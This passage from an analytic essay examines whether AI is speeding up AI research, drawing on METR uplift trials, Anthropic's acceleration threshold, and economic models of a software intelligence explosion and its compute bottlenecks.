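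METR's November pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gives more direct evidence that newer models help more. Participants had eight working hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours, a 1.8x speedup. Everyone had the same task, so participants couldn't distort the result by choosing which tasks to include. But agents are best at this kind of work, optimising code against a clear score, and a whole lab wouldn't speed up by the same factor.

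### Anthropic's twofold test

Anthropic has set itself a more demanding test, which is met only if AI has caused capabilities to improve at twice their historical rate for a sustained period. Its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 says this has not occurred. One impressive model would not meet the test, and neither would a doubling that comes from more compute or better ideas from people.

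Benchmark scores can help with the first and last conditions, but someone has to judge what caused a change in pace. Anthropic has used its staff's productivity estimates to do this. According to Todd, the company calculated that even a true 4x gain in researchers' productivity would speed up progress by less than 2x.

The published estimates have since moved close to the threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the Opus 5.5 card put the speedup at 1.5x or more. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7x, and METR's figure is higher mainly because it includes newer, unreleased models. But if AI accounts for 80% of a 1.9x acceleration, its contribution is about 1.7x, which doesn't meet the test. Ajeya Cotra of METR, however, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

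The data can't settle this, because the interval runs from 1.5x to 2.8x and AI's share is a rough guess. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish has said the company's forthcoming analysis will cover where it stands relative to the policy.

### A higher level or a faster rate

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, claimed in September 2026 that progress had become drastically faster since the summer. He made the claim in an essay urging the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", as quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Ramez Naam replied that capability had risen but the rate of improvement had not.

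A one-time jump and a lasting speedup lead to different forecasts. Suppose an index normally rises by 15 points a year, but the release of one large model adds a one-time jump of 7 points. Anyone who compares the start and end of that year would conclude from the 22-point rise that progress is about 1.5x as fast, but the index rises only 15 points the next year. For a one-time jump to produce a 29-point year, it would have to be 14 points, almost a full year's progress at the old rate.

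Naam had a good case in September, based on public data. Astra's score of 166 was on the existing trend. Naam had also converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch's scale to compare Mythos with other companies' models, and outside estimates of this kind also put Mythos roughly on trend. But a few months of scores could not have shown what Amodei described. If the pace had doubled in mid-June, the best model would have been less than 4 points ahead of trend by the time he wrote.

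Amodei, however, could see models that the public couldn't. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone fit a step up at Mythos with an otherwise unchanged rate, but argues that the internal models METR included rule out this explanation. I think METR's result makes a faster rate at Anthropic more likely, though not necessarily across the industry. It doesn't show that the rate is still rising. Globaia, citing writers at Scheme, notes that a single increase in pace fits the data about as well as a loop in which each improvement speeds up the next.

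The newest public score is also above the old trend. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the Epoch index in November 2026, 24 points higher than GPT-5 about 15 months earlier, which is a rate of 19 points a year. It scored 8 points higher than Astra did in September, a gain that would have taken more than half a year at the earlier pace but took about two months. So far the jump is based on one model, and earlier scores can move by a few points because Epoch recalculates the whole index as it adds models and benchmarks.

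## Economic models of AI improving AI

Capability scores don't yet show whether AI progress sped up once or is in a feedback loop that keeps accelerating it. Economists have instead divided the loop into steps, estimated the strength of each one, and worked out whether the whole loop could sustain itself.

Better algorithms produce a more capable model from the same training compute, the more capable model does more research, and the extra research produces better algorithms. But ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research effort. Progress keeps speeding up only if AI adds research effort faster than the remaining improvements get harder to find.

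### The three-factor condition

Cunningham and colleagues write the condition for a self-sustaining acceleration as

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

- The return to research is the percentage by which algorithms eventually improve when a lab permanently raises its research effort by 1%. To estimate it, divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Effort combines staff, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers, each weighted by its share of spending.
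- The second factor is how much research effort rises when models gain one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. This is the hardest of the three to measure.
- The third is how many points models gain when algorithms become more efficient. Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms and more training compute affect capability in the same way, so they use the slope of the index against compute.

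For the first factor, the return to research, they use a figure of 3x a year for software progress. Staff and chips at the leading labs have also been growing roughly 3x a year, so the return is ln 3 / ln 3, or 1. For the third, the index rises by about 6.5 points each time training compute grows 2.7-fold (an increase of 1 in its natural logarithm), or about 4.5 points per doubling.

They have almost no data on the second factor, so they calculate how large it would have to be. The threshold is 1 / 6.5, or about 15% more research effort for each index point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, for example, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

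This is because a lab that permanently raised its research effort by 1% would eventually make its algorithms 1% more efficient, which is worth 0.065 index points. If each point raises research effort by 15%, the better model would add about 1% to research effort, matching the original increase and starting another round. If the response were stronger, each round would be larger than the last.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI has actually raised engineers' productivity by about 9% per point. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out with Claude Code in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. Anthropic's staff later estimated that AI had made them four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so productivity rose by a factor of 4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09 per point, or about 9%. The strength of the loop is then 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or about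 0.6.

The 4x figure is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. The staff were also rating Mythos Preview, so the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8 may not be the right one to use.

### How the result changes with the inputs

Other plausible inputs give quite different results.

| Inputs | Strength of the loop |
| --- | --- |
| Published values | 0.6 |
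| AI makes people 4x as productive, but people are only a third of research input | 0.2 |
| AI raises research effort 1.55x instead of 4x | 0.2 |
| The whole fourfold gain came in the last 9 of the 16 points | 1.0 |
| Software improves 10x a year instead of 3x | 1.2 |
| Software improves 10x a year, with a lower slope that fits the index's actual rise | 0.7 |

The second row matters because research needs compute as well as people, and a survey of staff measures only how much more people produce. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries were about a third of the cost of training models. If people are a third of research input, making them 4x as productive raises research effort by 4^(1/3), or about 1.6x. This is close to Redwood Research's estimate of 1.55x for Anthropic's staff, which the third row applies to all research effort.

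The fourth row allows for AI becoming more useful over time. The 9% is an average, and Cunningham and colleagues expect that the response has been rising. Early models helped researchers so little that most of the gain may have come from the last few points. In that case, the loop could be near the threshold now, even though its average strength since 2025 was well below.

The 10x a year in the fifth row is Anson Ho's estimate. In his essay for Epoch AI, he warns that some analyses of AI automating AI research rest on overly conservative estimates. But changing this input means changing the slope too. With compute growing 5x a year, software progress of 10x a year and a slope of 6.5 would raise the index by about 25 points a year, but it has been rising by about 15. A slope of 3.8 would fit the actual rise, and it brings the loop back down to 0.7.

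The loop is therefore probably below the threshold, but the evidence isn't strong. In a research note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill call their calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

### If AI did all the research

The 0.6 applies to a period when AI only assisted people. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, examines what would happen if AI could do every research task while the amount of hardware stayed fixed. They use "software intelligence explosion" to mean a software-only acceleration after that point.

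In a toy model, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and after two papers the software is efficient enough to run two AI researchers on the same chips. The pace of progress after that depends on how many papers the next doubling requires.

| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed, slowing case | Time | Papers needed, accelerating case | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 months | 2 | 2 months |
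| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 months | 3 | 1.5 months |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 1.1 months |

Improvements get harder to find in both cases, but in the accelerating case the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty, so each doubling takes less time than the last. Taken literally, the model implies infinitely many doublings within eight months, but software would eventually reach some physical limit.

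The tipping point comes when each doubling requires exactly twice as many papers as the last. Eth and Davidson express this with r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles. Progress speeds up if r is above 1. r is close to the first factor in Cunningham and colleagues' condition. The other two factors can be left out because their product is 1, assuming that doubling efficiency doubles the number of researchers.

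The best evidence on r comes from image recognition, where r is about 1.4, with a 90% interval of 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimates for other areas of software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a common optimisation method), and 1.6 for how much data reinforcement learning needs. These studies mostly measured how efficiently a program reached a fixed result. Eth and Davidson raise the range to between 1 and 4, because software progress also makes models more capable and because post-training adds further gains. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had more hardware every year. Their case for r above 1 is plausible, but both adjustments are guesses and the final range is wide.

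### How large the acceleration could be

Davidson spelled out the adjustments in a second report, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), written with Tom Houlden.

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| Starting estimate, from image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Post-training, prompting and scaffolding add gains | 4 |
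| Compute for experiments no longer grows | 3 |
| Researchers can't explore new scales of hardware | 1.7 |
| Fewer easy improvements remain by 2030 | 1.2 |

The final estimate of 1.2 depends on every step. Without the first adjustment, it would be 0.6. Davidson and Houlden allow for errors of up to a factor of three in either direction, which gives a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Their roughly 60% probability that r is above 1 follows from this choice of range, so it isn't separate evidence.

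Davidson and Houlden also estimate how much faster software progress would become at the moment of full automation. They assume that each human researcher is replaced by 30 equally capable AI researchers who think 30 times as fast. In a simple economic model, the additional researchers speed up software progress 2.8x and the faster thinking 5.5x, for a total of about 15x. Five human AI researchers surveyed expected progress as a whole to be 2x to 20x as fast. Davidson and Houlden's median estimate for software is 8x, partly because earlier AI systems would already have found the easiest improvements.

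The last important input is how far software could improve before reaching a limit. A human brain uses roughly 10^24 operations in a lifetime of learning. If the first fully automated AI researcher takes 10^28 FLOP to train, software could become 10,000 times more efficient just by matching how efficiently a person learns. Data and learning methods better than the brain's might add much more. The final estimate, much of it guesswork, is that software could improve by between 6 and 16 factors of ten.

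Simulations with these inputs give about a 60% chance that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. A year of AI progress here means a year at the recent pace, with gains from both compute and software. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of those gains to software, so achieving three years of total progress through software alone would take six years' worth of software progress.

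These probabilities assume that AI can already do all the research and that nobody pauses to check its safety. Forecasters who had to consider that AI might not get that far were less confident. In an August 2025 study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and expert forecasters gave 8%.

### Can researchers replace experiments?

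Automated researchers would still have to test their ideas, and with hardware fixed they would all share the same chips. Research could keep accelerating if better thinking can replace experiments, but if every idea needs its own experiment, extra researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied how labs responded to prices to find out how easily compute can replace people. Compute has become much cheaper relative to wages, so a lab that can easily replace people with compute should have bought far more compute per employee. Using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, they estimated by what percentage compute per employee rises when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. A value above 1 means that people and compute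 can largely replace each other.

The estimate was 2.58, which suggests that compute is not a serious bottleneck. A second version counts experiments close in size to the lab's largest models. These experiments get more expensive as models grow, even though each operation gets cheaper. This version's estimate was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing unless the lab can also run more experiments.

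If the value is above 1, an explosion again depends on whether returns to research are high enough. If it is below 1, an explosion could happen only if software progress would accelerate even with a constant number of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

Their data don't show which of the two versions is right. They had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which 90% of research and development compute went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The two figures may be based on different definitions of training. But if the true ratio changed over the years, both versions' estimates could be wrong, especially the second's.

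Davidson and Houlden assume an intermediate case, where thinking and compute each account for half of research input. If both had been growing equally fast, fixing the amount of compute would halve the returns to research, reducing r from 4 to 2. The later adjustments would then lower r to about 0.8, so progress would slow after the initial jump. Davidson and Houlden instead cut r from 4 to 3 at this step, partly because labs haven't been able to run more experiments at the scale of their largest models, since those models have grown along with the supply of compute.

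Eth and Davidson argue that better software would relieve the compute shortage because each experiment would need less compute. If someone could train a model like GPT-3 on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments at that scale. Whitfill and Wu point out that this doesn't help with experiments near the frontier. The same improvement lets a lab train a more capable frontier model, so the number of frontier-sized experiments it can run stays the same.

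The disagreement is therefore mainly about how much researchers can learn from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute, which supports Eth and Davidson's view. Eth and Davidson also expect AI researchers to waste fewer experiments by catching bugs in advance and stopping runs as soon as the result is clear. In Whitfill and Wu's model, extrapolating from small experiments affects whether an explosion is possible only if AI keeps getting better at it.

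Training time could be another bottleneck, because large runs take months. Eth and Davidson reply that a lab could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten its training runs. With a 30x gain, it could train in a third of the time and still use ten times as much effective compute. They conclude that training time would delay an explosion but probably not prevent it.

Even with enough chips, millions of researchers might slow each other down. Phil Trammell argued in a July 2026 report for Epoch AI that progress may be limited by the ability to divide research into parts, coordinate the work and combine the results. Models of an intelligence explosion usually omit this limit.

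### Progress without larger training runs

Fixed compute might also limit which discoveries are useful. Since the Transformer's advantage seems to grow with scale, past software gains may have depended on growing training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

capability = min(A, T) × T

A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With T fixed at 100, improving A from 10 to 100 raises capability tenfold, from 1,000 to 10,000. Improving A from 100 to 1,000 has no effect until the lab gets more compute. Even a large number of AI researchers could then keep finding better algorithms without producing a better model.

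Scale dependence would also undermine the 0.6 estimate, which assumes that better algorithms and more compute have the same effect on capability. Josephson concludes that a software-only explosion is less likely than it might seem, because the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate.

Forethought's notes on scale-dependent algorithms compare software progress with growing and fixed training compute, using an earlier version of the estimates by Gundlach and colleagues. In those estimates, the compute needed for a given result halved about every 7 months as training runs grew, but only about every 13 months at a fixed 10^18 FLOP. Most of the reduction at fixed compute came from the switch to the Transformer. If the future is like the past, progress with fixed compute would be much slower than the usual estimates suggest.

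But the same notes give a reason to expect faster progress. If every increase in scale makes new algorithms worthwhile, we can learn little from past progress about what researchers would find at a scale nobody has reached. A lab that automated its research when training runs had grown to 10^32 FLOP might discover many methods that would have been useless at 10^27. Scale dependence could therefore make an explosion more likely, provided that compute grows enough before research is automated.

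Researchers could also turn to prompting, scaffolding and fine-tuning, which usually take little compute to test. Data filters also suit automated research, since researchers can test them on a small model. Cunningham and colleagues think filtering pre-training text was probably a one-time gain, but they are more optimistic about post-training data because AI systems could help design new reinforcement-learning environments.

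This kind of automation works best where a program can score the results. AI might therefore improve rapidly at coding, mathematics and optimising algorithms, but much more slowly at tasks that are hard to check. Cunningham and colleagues consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. The loop could still sustain itself if the narrow skills were enough to keep improving the algorithms.

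### Large accelerations that fade

A loop can add a lot of progress without sustaining itself. At a strength of about 0.6, a permanent 1% increase in research effort from outside the loop leads to another 0.59% from better AI, then 0.34%, then 0.20%, and so on. The total approaches 2.4%, more than double the original increase, but progress will slow down if the lab stops adding people and chips.

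Full automation could bring a much larger jump even if r is below 1. Eth and Davidson give an example with r at 0.7 and a first doubling that takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software becomes about 30 times better in ten months even though each doubling takes longer than the last.

Davidson and Houlden's equations give an even faster result if r is 0.7 and the other inputs have their median values. Software then starts out doubling every 11 days instead of every three months, and ten doublings take six to seven months instead of two and a half years. Because software accounts for only half of recent AI progress, ten doublings are equivalent to about 15 months of total progress at the recent pace. AI as a whole would improve a little more than twice as fast as before, even with no new chips. The value of r determines how long the rapid progress lasts.

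An acceleration may also fade because AI can improve only part of the training process. As in Amdahl's law, further gains in one step matter less and less once the other steps use most of the compute. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt, and they expect AI to help most with algorithms whose results take few resources to check.

Better software also lets each AI researcher run on less compute, so the same chips can support more of them. This second loop could push a lab over the threshold even if the first were too weak. In METR's test on the NanoGPT speedrun, however, the agents' gains diminished quickly after the first few thousand dollars of spending, which suggests that the second loop is currently weak too.

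Higher revenue can keep the process going by paying for more chips and data, which produce better models. This could also sustain an acceleration, but not one driven by software alone.

### What the authors ask labs to publish

Most of these disagreements are about quantities that labs know or could measure. Cunningham and colleagues list the data that would help most.

| Question | Current evidence | Data requested from labs |
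| --- | --- | --- |
| How fast do algorithms improve? | Outside estimates, which are uncertain for models since 2024 | Training compute of newer models, and efficiency gains at several scales |
| How fast is research effort growing? | Total staff and estimates of compute | Yearly research spending, with an index of input prices |
| What do labs spend it on? | Rough estimates for experiments, almost nothing for AI researchers | Separate figures for staff, experiments, data and running AI researchers |
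| Who does the research? | Total headcount | Numbers of researchers and engineers by seniority |
| How much does a more capable model help? | Self-reported productivity | Randomised trials, and the share of technical advances that AI produced |
| How much does post-training contribute? | Few public figures | Compute used for post-training, and spending on data |
| Can people replace experimental compute? | Two conflicting estimates | Experiments that give teams random amounts of labour and compute |

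The figure for running AI researchers matters especially because it is changing quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Outsiders don't know how large that share is, so they can't tell how much this growth adds to research effort. If effort is growing much faster than 3x a year while software progress stays at 3x a year, the return to research is below 1.

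METR's November pilot was similar to the randomised trials on the list, and participants worked 1.8x as fast with the newer model as with the older one. If the models were 8 index points apart, for example, each point would increase speed by about 7.6%, compounded. Running the same comparison on many kinds of research work would estimate the second factor much better than asking staff how productive they feel.

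Experiments that vary both labour and compute would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues also suggest surveying research managers about how much more progress they'd make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both. If managers expected little from either one alone but a lot from both together, that would suggest that extra AI researchers can't make up for a shortage of compute.
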